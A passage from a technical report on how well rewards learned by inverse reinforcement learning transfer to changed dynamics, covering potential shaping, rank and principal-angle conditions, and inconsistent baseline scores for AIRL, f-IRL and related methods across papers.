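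The swap doesn't catch every wrong reward, though. Suppose the learner had returned a state-only reward of 9 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B. This also fits the demonstrations, because the agent can only go from S to A or B, and −9 is better than −11. After the swap, an agent trained on this reward correctly chooses b to reach A. To expose the error, the tester can change b so that it leaves the agent in S. The agent then stays in S to collect 9 at every step and earns no true reward, while the oracle keeps going to A.

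The table gives the true reward per two steps in each target environment.

| Change | Oracle | Trained on the action-based reward | Trained on the state-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions go astray 20% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Actions a and b swap | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Action b stays in S | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the old policy of always choosing a scores 1, the same as the oracle. The change would therefore be too small by the earlier check, which compares policy transfer with the oracle. It still exposes the state-based reward because it gives the agent a new option, staying in S, which that reward overvalues. The check only measures whether a learned reward has room to do better than the old policy, so it misses cases like this one, where a wrong reward does worse.

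### Two meanings of shaping

Both wrong rewards in the example are the true reward with shaping added. Whether shaping is harmless depends on what the reward takes as input.

The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the current state s and the next state s′. If the learned reward takes both as inputs, the simulator supplies the next state the agent reaches. The terms then cancel along any path, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics.

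A reward that takes only the state and the action has no access to the next state. It can contain shaping only if it has the source environment's next state built in. For deterministic dynamics, Fu and colleagues write such a reward as

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to in the source environment. If the action leads somewhere else in the target, the added terms no longer cancel, and the best policy can change.

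The action-based reward comes from this formula with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B. Subtracting the potential cancels the true rewards of 1 in A and −1 in B. In S, the shaping adds 0.9 for action a and −0.9 for action b, and dividing by 0.9 gives the +1 and −1 of the example. If the reward had kept the next state as an input, it would have been 0.9 for reaching A by either action, and the agent would have switched to b after the swap.

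For the state-based reward, the potentials are 0 in S and 10 in both A and B. The shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 in S for either action and subtracts 10 in A and B, which gives rewards of 9 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B. The reward doesn't depend on the action because both actions lead to states with the same potential. A state-only reward can therefore also depend on the old dynamics. This is consistent with the theorem of Fu and colleagues on state-only rewards, because the theorem requires a chain of links between all states, and in this example no state leads to both S and A in one step.

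*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes shaping from S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same under one set of dynamics. The slippery grid described earlier is an example. A transition that never happens under those dynamics doesn't affect the average, so its reward can take any value.

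Building the source environment's next state into a reward amounts to shaping followed by S′-redistribution. In the three-state example, ordinary shaping would give −0.9 if action a led to B, whereas the action-based reward gives +0.9 for a wherever it leads. This difference can't be observed in the source environment, because a never leads to B there.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution. The first two preserve this order under any dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same. S′-redistribution is guaranteed to preserve it only under the source dynamics, so a tester who wants to expose this kind of difference has to change the transition probabilities.

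### What demonstrations can establish

Skalse and Abate (2024) apply this analysis to three standard models of the expert. An optimal expert always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. A maximum-causal-entropy expert gives up some return to act more randomly. Under all three models, S′-redistribution leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations can't reveal it.

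They also prove that making the change in dynamics smaller doesn't reduce the largest possible error. For any change, however slight, some rewards that fit the demonstrations are as far apart in the target environment as the paper's distance measure allows. This can happen because rewards can be large. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability, and the learned reward is 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other. The average reward is 0. If the probabilities shift to 51 and 49 per cent, the average becomes 20, far more than a true reward of 1.

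Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem, because shaping that cancels at one value of γ doesn't cancel at another. A tester who learns the reward with γ = 0.99 and retrains with γ = 0.95 has changed the discount factor as well as the dynamics.

The learner can reduce ambiguity about the reward by watching the expert under more than one set of dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022). The result assumes that the expert acts slightly randomly, so that the frequency of each action reflects how much better it is than the others, and that the learner knows these frequencies exactly.

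Under those assumptions, one environment determines a state–action reward up to shaping with that environment's next states built in. A second environment builds in different next states. Only rewards that fit the expert in both remain possible, and if they all differ from the true reward by a constant, any of them will transfer to any dynamics. This happens when

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

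Here P⁰ and P¹ contain the two environments' transition probabilities, |S| is the number of states, and E is a matrix that assigns each state's potential to all of its actions. The rank is the number of independent reward changes that shaping can produce across the two environments. Each environment contributes |S| changes, one for each state's potential, but adding a constant to the reward is possible in both, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. A lower rank means that shaping can also produce some other reward change in both environments.

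The original and swapped versions of the three-state environment fail this test because their rank is 4 and the condition requires 5. The state-based reward of 9, −9 and −11 fits the expert in both versions because the expert cannot stay in S in either. Demonstrations from the version in which b stays in S would remove the remaining ambiguity.

### How different two environments are

The rank condition is either met or not, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that meeting it can mean very little when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, with a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

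The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, the experts' choices hardly matter, so their behaviour reveals very little about their reward. The true reward with its sign reversed fits both experts almost perfectly. In a new environment that lets the agent stay in state 1 or leave it, a policy trained on the reversed reward has a suboptimality of about 4.81.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with angles. Each possible reward can be pictured as a point on a plane. Perfect knowledge of the expert in one environment narrows the true reward down to a line, and every point on that line explains the expert's behaviour equally well. With a finite number of demonstrations, the line widens into a strip. A second environment gives another strip, and the true reward lies somewhere in the overlap. The overlap is small if the strips cross at a right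 angle, but if they are nearly parallel it is long and thin, and some points in it are far from the true reward.

If each strip extends a distance w on either side of its centre line and the lines cross at an angle θ, the farthest point in the overlap is w / sin(θ/2) from the crossing. This distance is 1.4w at 90 degrees, 11.5w at 10 degrees and 115w at 1 degree.

With many states, the reward changes that a learner cannot detect in an environment form a flat space of many dimensions. Describing how two of these spaces lie relative to each other takes more than one angle, and these are called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero for two environments, because the learner cannot detect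 a constant added to the reward in either one.

The second principal angle, θ₂, measures how well two source environments combine for learning a reward that transfers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an upper bound on suboptimality in any new environment that is proportional to 1/sin²(θ₂/2). Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the bound about 66 times larger.

For a test with one source and one target, the largest principal angle between them matters more. If it is small, any reward that nearly explains the expert in the source must also do well in the target. This helps someone who wants to use the reward, but it makes for a poor test, because such a reward will score well whether or not it is the true one. A large angle removes this guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that a particular wrong reward will fail.

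This guarantee is consistent with the result that even slight changes can be disastrous, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be, which rules out cases like the 1,000 and −1,000 above.

They tested the theory on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. The learner saw one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind of the same strength. They used four wind strengths and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert, and repeated each setting with 10 sets of demonstrations. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action did what a different action had done before. Stronger wind made the second principal angle larger. As the theory predicts, stronger wind also brought the learned reward closer to the true one and improved that reward's performance in both target environments.

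The bounds are too loose to predict scores. For a common type of slightly random expert, with four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound for two source environments contains a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. The angles are more useful for comparing possible pairs of environments.

### A rank condition for state-only rewards

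Most robot tests learn a state-only reward from one environment, as Fu and colleagues did. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simple condition for when this should work:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The paper argues that, as γ approaches 1, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward learned by AIRL to be correct up to a constant, and therefore to transfer to all dynamics.

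The three-state example shows that meeting the rank condition does not guarantee transfer. The expert moves from S to A and back, and would return to S from B, so P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires. But the state-based reward of 9 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B explains the expert's behaviour and fails when action b stays in S. The same happens with γ = 1, except that the 9 becomes 10.

The error in the proof comes from averaging over the expert's actions. If a state-only reward differs from the true one by shaping, the difference in each state must be the same for every action, because a state-only reward can't depend on the action. All the actions available in a state must therefore lead to the same average potential. The proof starts with one equation for each state and action, but averaging them loses this requirement, and the equations that remain allow many wrong rewards.

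The rank of P − I shows whether the expert eventually ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. It does not reflect what else the expert could have done, even though the expert's choices reveal its preferences only if it had alternatives.

A sound condition has to compare actions. In each state, the next-state probabilities of one action are subtracted from those of each other action, and the results form the rows of a matrix. If the matrix has rank |S| − 1, the potential must be constant, so a state-only reward that exactly explains a slightly random expert is correct up to a constant. The three-state environment has only one useful comparison, A against B, but two are required. The random 16-state processes of Fu and colleagues had four actions, which gives three independent comparisons per state and 48 in total, when only 15 are required. With random probabilities, 48 comparisons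 will almost always be enough, which is consistent with AIRL recovering the reward there.

The chain-of-links condition of Fu and colleagues has a similar gap when the dynamics are random. If every action moves the agent to a random state, all the states are linked, but the expert's choices have no consequences, so we can't learn anything about the reward from them. The proof holds for deterministic dynamics, where each action leads to a single next state.

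*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also argues that large environments almost always meet its rank condition. Since P is usually unknown, the paper treats it as random, drawing each state's next-state probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the states equally likely. It proves that P − I almost certainly has one singular value of zero, with all the others close to 1. Each zero singular value lowers the rank by one, so the condition holds by a wide margin when the others are near 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave results consistent with this.

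This assumption doesn't suit mazes or robots because it implies that an agent could jump from any state to almost any other in one step. An agent in a maze can reach only neighbouring cells, and a robot's joints move only slightly in one step. For example, an agent in a corridor of 100 cells might step left or right with equal probability and stay put when a wall blocks it. The smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is then about 0.0005, so the rank condition still holds, but with almost no margin.

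The paper allows for obstacles by setting some probabilities to zero in a few rows, but in a real maze, nearly all the probabilities in every row are zero. In the paper's maze simulation, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers widened. The paper states that its theory covers only a limited number of such changes.

The paper concludes that when AIRL's rewards transfer badly, the cause is the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than AIRL itself. Its experiments with different algorithms may support that conclusion, but the rank condition doesn't.

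### A test on 1,000 unseen environments

Villin and colleagues varied how much the source environments differ, then scored the learned rewards in many unseen environments. Each environment has 20 states and 5 actions. For each of 20 random seeds, they built 10 source environments, collected 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and learned a reward with a separate value for each of the 100 state–action pairs.

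The sets were graded by principal angle. A search program generated candidate sets, kept those closest to a target angle and altered them at random, for up to 500 rounds. The angles in the table are converted from radians to degrees.

| Type of set | Target | Mean second angle | Mean largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Largest angle 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Similar | Second angle 0° | 0° | 56° |
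| Uniformly diverse | Second angle 45° for every pair | 2° | 66° |
| Arbitrarily diverse | Second angle 60°, but uneven across the set | 33° | 83° |

The search missed its target for the uniformly diverse sets by a wide margin. If the reported average of 2 degrees is correct, these sets are much more like the "similar" ones than their name suggests.

With equivalent environments, all the methods performed about equally well, as expected, since every environment reveals the same information. As the sets of environments became more diverse, methods that learned from only one environment fell behind.

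Villin and colleagues then drew 1,000 new environments at random for each seed. Unlike the source environments, which were deterministic, the new ones had stochastic dynamics. The next table gives the suboptimality in the worst of the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better).

| Method | Uniformly diverse sources | Arbitrarily diverse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environment chosen each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
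| Reward, environments in turn at first, then chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, one policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The first two rows are for the method that Villin and colleagues propose. It estimates which environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and selects that environment for the next demonstration. Environment design is an earlier method that also selects environments.

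Behavioural cloning beat reward learning when both used only one environment, by 15.05 to 18.18 and by 20.01 to 24.36. The standard errors are all below 0.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the learned reward may have encoded the old dynamics, because it could depend on the action. A policy newly trained on that reward would be optimised for the resulting errors, while the cloned policy only repeated the expert's old choices. In the maze experiment of Fu and colleagues, state–action rewards likewise scored slightly below policy transfer.

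Learning from several environments helped much more on the uniformly diverse sets than on the arbitrarily diverse ones. On the uniformly diverse sets, taking the 10 environments in turn reduced the suboptimality from 18.18 to 3.15. RIME also did well there, even though it learns a single policy and no reward, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the variety of demonstrations. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, taking the environments in turn gave a suboptimality of 19.59, barely better than cloning one expert. Choosing the environments reduced this to 12.63.

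The arbitrarily diverse sets had a much larger average second angle but produced worse rewards, so the average angle is a poor measure of how useful a set of environments is. This doesn't contradict Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, which gives only an upper bound. Villin and colleagues' theory depends instead on whether at least one source environment reveals each part of the reward that matters in the target. If no source environment reveals one of those parts, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error.

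The scores are also hard to interpret as task performance, because the return includes a bonus for acting randomly. A policy that chooses all five actions equally often earns a bonus of about 0.08 per step, similar in size to the true reward for a typical state–action pair, which is at most about 0.1. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how random the policies were. The table also has no score for a random policy, which would show whether a suboptimality of 0.18 is large or small.

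In a second experiment, Villin and colleagues used sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and it earned rewards by waiting at any of three goals. The shortest route to a goal ranged from 4 to about 44 steps, and walls cut off every goal in roughly a third of the mazes.

When the method chose mazes from the beginning, 20 demonstrations gave the same worst-case suboptimality as 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in turn. The version that started by taking mazes in turn needed about 60 to catch up. These scores cover the same 100 mazes available for demonstrations, though 20 demonstrations can come from at most 20 of them.

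The method often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. If the expert can't reach any goal but has room to move, it wanders at random, which shows that no cell it can reach is better than another. An impossible maze can therefore be useful for observing the expert, but not as a target environment, because even the oracle would fail there.

### Checking a robot test

These small environments lack several of the difficulties of a robot test. Villin and colleagues could compute the best policy for any reward, so a low score could not come from a failed training run. Their learned reward was a table with a separate entry for every state and action, whereas a robot's reward network has to generalise to body positions that were not in its training data. They also assumed the expert's degree of randomness was known.

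The dynamics also changed in different ways. Each of the 1,000 unseen environments had transitions physically unrelated to those of the source, whereas a disabled ant obeys the same physics as the original and most of its body works as before. A method could therefore do badly in the random environments but well on the ant. The opposite is also possible, since the random environments don't test balance, contact with the ground or long sequences of coordinated movements. Because the learned rewards depended on both state and action, the success of behavioural cloning doesn't show that it would beat a state-only reward on a robot.

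Principal angles are also impractical to calculate for a robot. With 20 states and 5 actions, the calculation uses a 100-by-20 matrix for each environment. But a robot's state is a list of continuous numbers, and dividing just 10 of them into 10 intervals each would give 10 billion states.

A tester can still check a robot environment directly by planting a wrong reward in it. The tester knows the true reward and has the source simulator, which is enough to build the old dynamics into a reward on purpose:

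1. Choose a potential Φ. A natural choice is an estimate of how much return the source expert would collect from each state.
2. At each step in the target environment, set the source simulator to the robot's current state, apply the robot's action there, and record the next state.
3. Pay the robot the true reward plus γΦ(recorded next state) − Φ(current state).
4. Train a new policy on this reward in the target environment and score it by the true reward.

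This is Fu and colleagues' formula with the source simulator in place of T(s, a). With the suggested potential, the planted reward in the source environment measures how much better or worse an action is than the expert's usual behaviour. Fu and colleagues show that AIRL without a separate shaping term learns the same quantity, so the planted error is realistic.

If the new policy scores close to the oracle, the target environment can't expose this error, so a high score for a learned reward would not rule it out. If the policy scores badly, the tester should also train a policy on the planted reward in the source environment, where it should do well because the shaping terms cancel. If both policies score badly, the reward is hard to train on, and the low score in the target is weak evidence about the effect of the change in dynamics.

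Each planted reward checks for only one kind of error. In the three-state environment, swapping the actions exposed the action-based reward but not the state-based one. It is therefore worth planting several wrong rewards, including some that depend only on the state.

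## Choosing the data, the baselines and their tuning

Two research teams can run the same method in the same pair of environments and report very different scores because one team gave the learner more demonstrations or spent longer tuning its settings. To interpret a transfer score, readers need to know what data each method received, which other methods the researchers ran, and how they tuned each one.

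### What the learner may see

In the basic test, the learner gets demonstrations from one source environment and nothing from the target, but the amount and kind of data vary between papers. AIRL needs the expert's states and actions, while the method in *f-IRL* can learn from states alone. Samin Arnob collected 50 demonstrations from the five best expert policies in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a single demonstration for all but one of their tasks in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*.

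Behavioural cloning can be a weak or strong baseline depending on the number of demonstrations. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, cloned an expert on the ordinary ant. The clone scored −1,133 with one demonstration and 4,338.5 with 16, not far below the expert's 4,875.1. If a learned reward beats a clone trained on one demonstration, the reason may only be that the clone had too little data.

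A learner that watches the expert in several source environments can rule out more wrong rewards, so the comparison is fair only if the other methods also get data from several environments. Otherwise, a better score may come from the extra data rather than the algorithm.

Some learners also choose the environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner picks an environment, observes the expert there, updates its estimate of the reward and picks again. The aim is to find environments where the expert's behaviour will resolve the remaining uncertainty about the reward. A good score could still come from the variety of environments rather than from how they were chosen. Giving another learner the same number of environments in a fixed order separates the two explanations. In the paper's comparison, environment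 design did better than a fixed order on one type of environment set and slightly worse on the other. The tester also has to keep the target environment off the list that the learner chooses from.

### Expert states from the target environment

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) lets the learner see some of the expert's behaviour in the target environment. In its tests, both the dynamics and the goal can change. For example, if the demonstrations show a robot running slowly on ice and fast on tarmac, the target might be running fast on ice, a combination missing from those demonstrations.

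The learner gets complete expert trajectories from the source environments, without the actions. It also gets a random 20 per cent of the states in one expert trajectory from the target environment. Gui and colleagues call these states anchors. The simulator labels every state with a phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running.

ConTraIRL calculates the reward for a state s as

r̂(s) = Φ_d(s) · z_d + Φ_g(s) · z_g

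The neural networks Φ_d and Φ_g each turn the state s into a short list of numbers, meant to describe the dynamics for Φ_d and the goal for Φ_g. The list z_d is the average output of Φ_d over expert states that share the target's dynamics, and z_g is the average output of Φ_g over expert states that share the target's goal. Both averages use only expert states from the same phase as s. The dot products are large when the lists are similar, so the reward is highest when the robot's state resembles the expert's in both respects.

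Training pulls together the outputs for expert states that share a phase and the relevant factor, and pushes apart the outputs for other pairs. It also separates the learner's states from the expert's, much as a discriminator would.

With 20 per cent of the target states, ConTraIRL scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on four simulated robots, where 1 is the expert's true return. Gui and colleagues then reduced the number of anchors for one robot, HalfCheetah:

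| Target expert states available | ConTraIRL | PCIL | SFM | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Without anchors, every method failed. The experiment therefore tests few-shot learning, or learning a new task from a few examples. It measures how much target data a learner needs, which is useful, but a high score doesn't show that a reward learned elsewhere still works after the change. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work.

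The scores for SFM (successor feature matching) support this reading. SFM learns no explicit reward and trains a policy to visit states whose features match the expert's. With 20 per cent of the target states, it scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the four robots, only 0.05 to 0.07 below ConTraIRL. ConTraIRL's lead grew to 0.22 when both had 10 per cent, so the source demonstrations may matter more when anchors are scarcer. Training a learner only on the anchors would show how much the source demonstrations add.

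ConTraIRL differs from the basic test in two other ways. It trains a policy in the target environment while still learning the reward, instead of fixing the reward first, so the reward can adapt to what that policy does there. The phase labels also give a hint about the task, because a change from "walking" to "running" reveals that the robot is making progress.

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, introduced TraIRL. The method learns a compressed description of the state, shared across several source environments, and defines the reward on it. Gui and colleagues describe TraIRL as able to transfer to similar targets without demonstrations from those targets. It scored poorly in the table, where the goal changed as well as the dynamics, a case it was not built for. When only the dynamics changed,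 it scored between 0.96 and 0.98, about the same as ConTraIRL.

That second comparison is closer to this report's subject but has the same weakness. Gui and colleagues provided 20 per cent of the expert's states for each target unless they specified otherwise, and they mention no exception for this comparison. They don't report TraIRL's score when only the dynamics change and the learner gets no anchors.

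The methods differed more in a harder test, in which a simulated robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while working around obstacles. Again, each target combined a task and an arrangement of obstacles that the learner had seen separately but never together. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, SFM in 31 per cent and TraIRL in 4 per cent. These learners had anchors too, so the result shows that ConTraIRL made better use of the available data. It does not show that ConTraIRL could have succeeded without the target states.

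### Which baseline answers which objection

Policy transfer tests whether the old behaviour would have worked in the changed environment anyway. The test is informative only if the imitator is good, since a policy that never learned to walk will also fail on a damaged ant. Hoshino and colleagues used two strong imitators, DAC and OPOLO, which make better use of past experience than GAIL. Both came close to the expert's performance in the source environment, so the change in the body, rather than poor imitation, caused their failures on an ant with doubled legs. DAC scored −4.1 and OPOLO −23.5 when run unchanged on that ant, while the oracle scored 5,419.4.

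The same experiment shows why the table should include policy transfer even when it fails. Training a new policy on AIRL's learned reward gave worse scores (−42.8 on the long-legged ant and −44.4 in the maze) than reusing DAC's old policy without retraining (−4.1 and −32.1).

Another objection is that a sufficiently adaptable policy might not need a reward. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduces RIME, which trains such a policy by imitating several experts, each acting under different dynamics. If a tester learns a reward from several source environments, RIME is a natural baseline because it can use the same demonstrations. It was a strong competitor in Villin and colleagues' comparison.

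Comparing a state-only reward with a state–action reward helps to test why the state-only reward transfers, as Fu and colleagues did with the two versions of AIRL. But *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method, EAIRL, that learns a reward that depends on the action and still transfers well.

EAIRL uses empowerment, a measure of how strongly the agent's actions can influence the next state, as the potential in its shaping term. Empowerment also steers the policy towards states where the agent has more control. The table gives the mean true return and standard deviation over five runs.

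| Reward | Uses actions | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | No | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL | Yes | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| EAIRL | Yes | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| True reward (oracle) | – | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

The ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to the true reward for walking, which includes a penalty for large torques that a state-only reward can't represent. If they are right, Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply to the ant, because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Leaving the action out of the reward then removes one source of error but introduces another.

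The action-based version of AIRL is the important control because it takes the same inputs as EAIRL. It scores far lower, so adding the action can't be the reason EAIRL does better. Empowerment is a plausible reason, but so is tuning, because Qureshi and colleagues chose settings for EAIRL's reward learning, whereas AIRL ran with the settings its developers had suggested.

Including an older, simpler method also helps show whether a new algorithm adds anything. Ni and colleagues, who developed f-IRL, compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), which raises the reward for states that the expert visits more often than the current policy does and lowers it for states the expert visits less. On the disabled ant, MaxEnt IRL scored 145.5 and f-IRL 141.1. Both learned rewards got the ant to move forward, but f-IRL had no visible benefit over the older method in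 this test.

### AIRL's score depends on who runs it

AIRL is the usual baseline in transfer tests, and later researchers have had very different results with it. Ni and colleagues wrote a version that trained its policy with SAC, and for each robot they tuned the learning rates and the amount of past experience stored. Even without a change of dynamics, this version earned at most 1 per cent of the expert's return on three of four robots, and 19 per cent on HalfCheetah. For the disabled ant, they used the published AIRL score instead.

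They copied the policy-transfer score for GAIL too, but apparently from the wrong column. Their table gives −29.9 for the disabled ant, but Fu and colleagues reported that score for the maze and −58.8 for the ant. GAIL comes last either way, but anyone who takes the baseline from the later paper will repeat the mistake.

The oracle score in the same table, 315.5, is also identical to the 2017 score, although Ni and colleagues trained their own policies with a different algorithm. Arnob's oracle, trained with SAC on the disabled ant, scored 1,089. If both studies used the same ant and episode length, f-IRL's 141.1 would be 13 per cent of the oracle score rather than 45 per cent.

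The next table lists the AIRL scores from the original paper and four later ones, with the oracle's score in brackets. Where a paper reports more than one version of AIRL, the table uses the state-only version.

| Paper | Version of AIRL | Demonstrations | Runs | Maze | Altered ant | Comparable with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues (2017) | Original, TRPO | Not stated | 5 | −8.82 (−8.45) | 130.3 (315.5) | – |
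| Qureshi and colleagues (2018) | Suggested settings, TRPO | Not stated | 5 | −8.07 (−4.98) | 175.5 (432.7) | Roughly, but the oracles differ |
| Arnob (2020) | New variant, SAC | 50 | 10 | Solved, but with high variance; plot only (−7.33) | Failed; plot only (1,089) | No: different algorithm |
| Ni and colleagues (2020) | Own SAC version fell short | 16 or 32 | Not stated | Not tested | 130.3, copied (315.5) | Not a new result |
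| Hoshino and colleagues (2021) | Tuned learning rates, algorithm not stated | 16 in the maze | 5 | −44.4 (−8.4) | −9.1 (729.9) | No: different ant, and the maze's goal varies |

The rerun by Qureshi and colleagues is the closest to a replication. Their raw ant score is 45 points higher than the original, but in both papers the ant reaches 41 per cent of the oracle's score. Their standard deviation also adds information missing from the 2017 results. The five ants averaged 176 with a standard deviation of 27, so they must all have learned a mediocre gait, rather than some walking well and others not at all.

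The maze result looks less impressive in the rerun. AIRL scored slightly better than in the original, but the oracle improved much more, so the gap between them grew from 0.37 to 3.09. Either the original oracle had not finished learning or the two mazes differ in some detail. The claim that AIRL's reward is almost perfect therefore depends on the oracle's score as much as on AIRL's.

Arnob's result is for a new algorithm that keeps AIRL's discriminator but changes much of the rest of the training. The policy trains with SAC on stored experience and receives the reward network's output directly, without the bonus for randomness in the original formula. This version learned to behave like the expert on the healthy ant but failed to teach the disabled one.

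Hoshino and colleagues changed the test as well as the method. Their "Amputated Ant" has two shortened front legs, whereas the ant that Venuto and colleagues gave the same name has only one shortened front leg. Scores for the long-legged "BigAnt" are even harder to compare, because the oracle reached 5,419.4 in one paper and 142.9 in the other. Two scores are therefore not necessarily comparable just because their environments share a name.

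AIRL did well in the two papers that used TRPO and badly in most of the others. This makes the training algorithm a likely cause, but the papers also differ in their code, their data and the ants' bodies. A researcher who wants to use AIRL as a baseline would do best to start from the original code and reproduce the published score before changing anything.

### Baselines that fail before the dynamics change

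Some of these low scores have nothing to do with transfer. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiments on the ordinary ant, AIRL scored −44.0 with one demonstration and 21.7 with 16, while the expert scored 4,875.1. They attribute this to too little training, because they stopped after a million steps and AIRL can learn only from newly collected experience. Since AIRL failed on the ordinary ant, its failure on an altered ant is weak evidence about transfer, as was the case for GAN-GCL in the 2017 experiments.

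This remains a problem in recent work. Chen and colleagues tested their method, PIRO, against a dozen others. PIRO limits how far the reward can move in each update to keep learning stable. They reused the demonstrations from *f-IRL* and kept each method's original settings, except for using the same batch size and number of training steps for all methods. On the ordinary ant, the expert scored 5,926.2, PIRO 5,967.2, AIRL 991.4 and f-IRL 980.4.

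The standard ant earns a point for every step in which it stays healthy, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an ant that stands still scores about 1,000. GAIL scored 996.9 and another method, P²IL, scored 976.6, so their ants had probably learned little more than how not to fall over.

The next table shows how much results for the same method can differ between papers. Each entry is the share of the expert's return that a method achieved on the ordinary ant after learning from one demonstration.

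| Method | *f-IRL* (2020) | Hoshino and colleagues (2021) | Chen and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | −23% | 28% |
| AIRL | 0% | −1% | 17% |
| f-IRL | 63–82% | 66% | 17% |
| DAC | Not tested | 97% | 16% |

Ni and colleagues rounded negative scores up to zero, so some entries of 0 per cent in the first column may originally have been negative. The range for f-IRL covers three versions of the method.

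A simulated ant trained with DAC nearly matched the expert in 2021 but apparently couldn't walk in 2025. The methods had not changed, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran them. Chen and colleagues used a newer version of the ant than the earlier papers did. They also report that software conflicts kept them from running some methods, including DAC, on certain tasks, so the move to new software may have hurt other results as well.

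Standardising the training budget can put a baseline at a disadvantage. Settings that work with one batch size may fail with another, and a method that discards old experience needs more steps than one that reuses it. Methods can also differ in computing time for the same number of steps. An iteration of AIRL took 5 to 8 seconds, compared with 96 to 178 seconds for PIRO. It would be fairer to give each method the settings and training time it was designed for and to report the steps and computing time alongside the score.

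A baseline should therefore pass two checks in the source environment before it enters a transfer test. The policy trained alongside the reward should perform nearly as well as the expert, and so should a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward. Ni and colleagues ran the second check for f-IRL, and the new policies earned 82 per cent of the expert's return on the ordinary ant, so a low transfer score for that reward would have been informative. If a method fails either check, the researcher can fix it or mark it as untrained, but shouldn't report it as a failure to transfer.

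Chen and colleagues' own transfer test has no baselines. They learned a reward in LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, then added random wind and trained a new policy on the same reward. They show pictures of individual landings, most of them successful, but report no average score. They did not compare the new policy with an oracle or with the old policy, which might have coped with the wind just as well. The disabled ant would have been a more informative test, because PIRO had clearly learned to control the healthy ant. The 2022 maximum-likelihood method, which scored 5,382.5 on the healthy ant, would have been a suitable baseline.

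### Choosing settings without looking at the target

Learning a reward involves many settings, such as learning rates, network sizes and when to stop training. Researchers usually try several and keep the best. Tuning leakage occurs when they choose the settings that give the highest true return in the target environment, a risk raised earlier about the grid search of Fu and colleagues.

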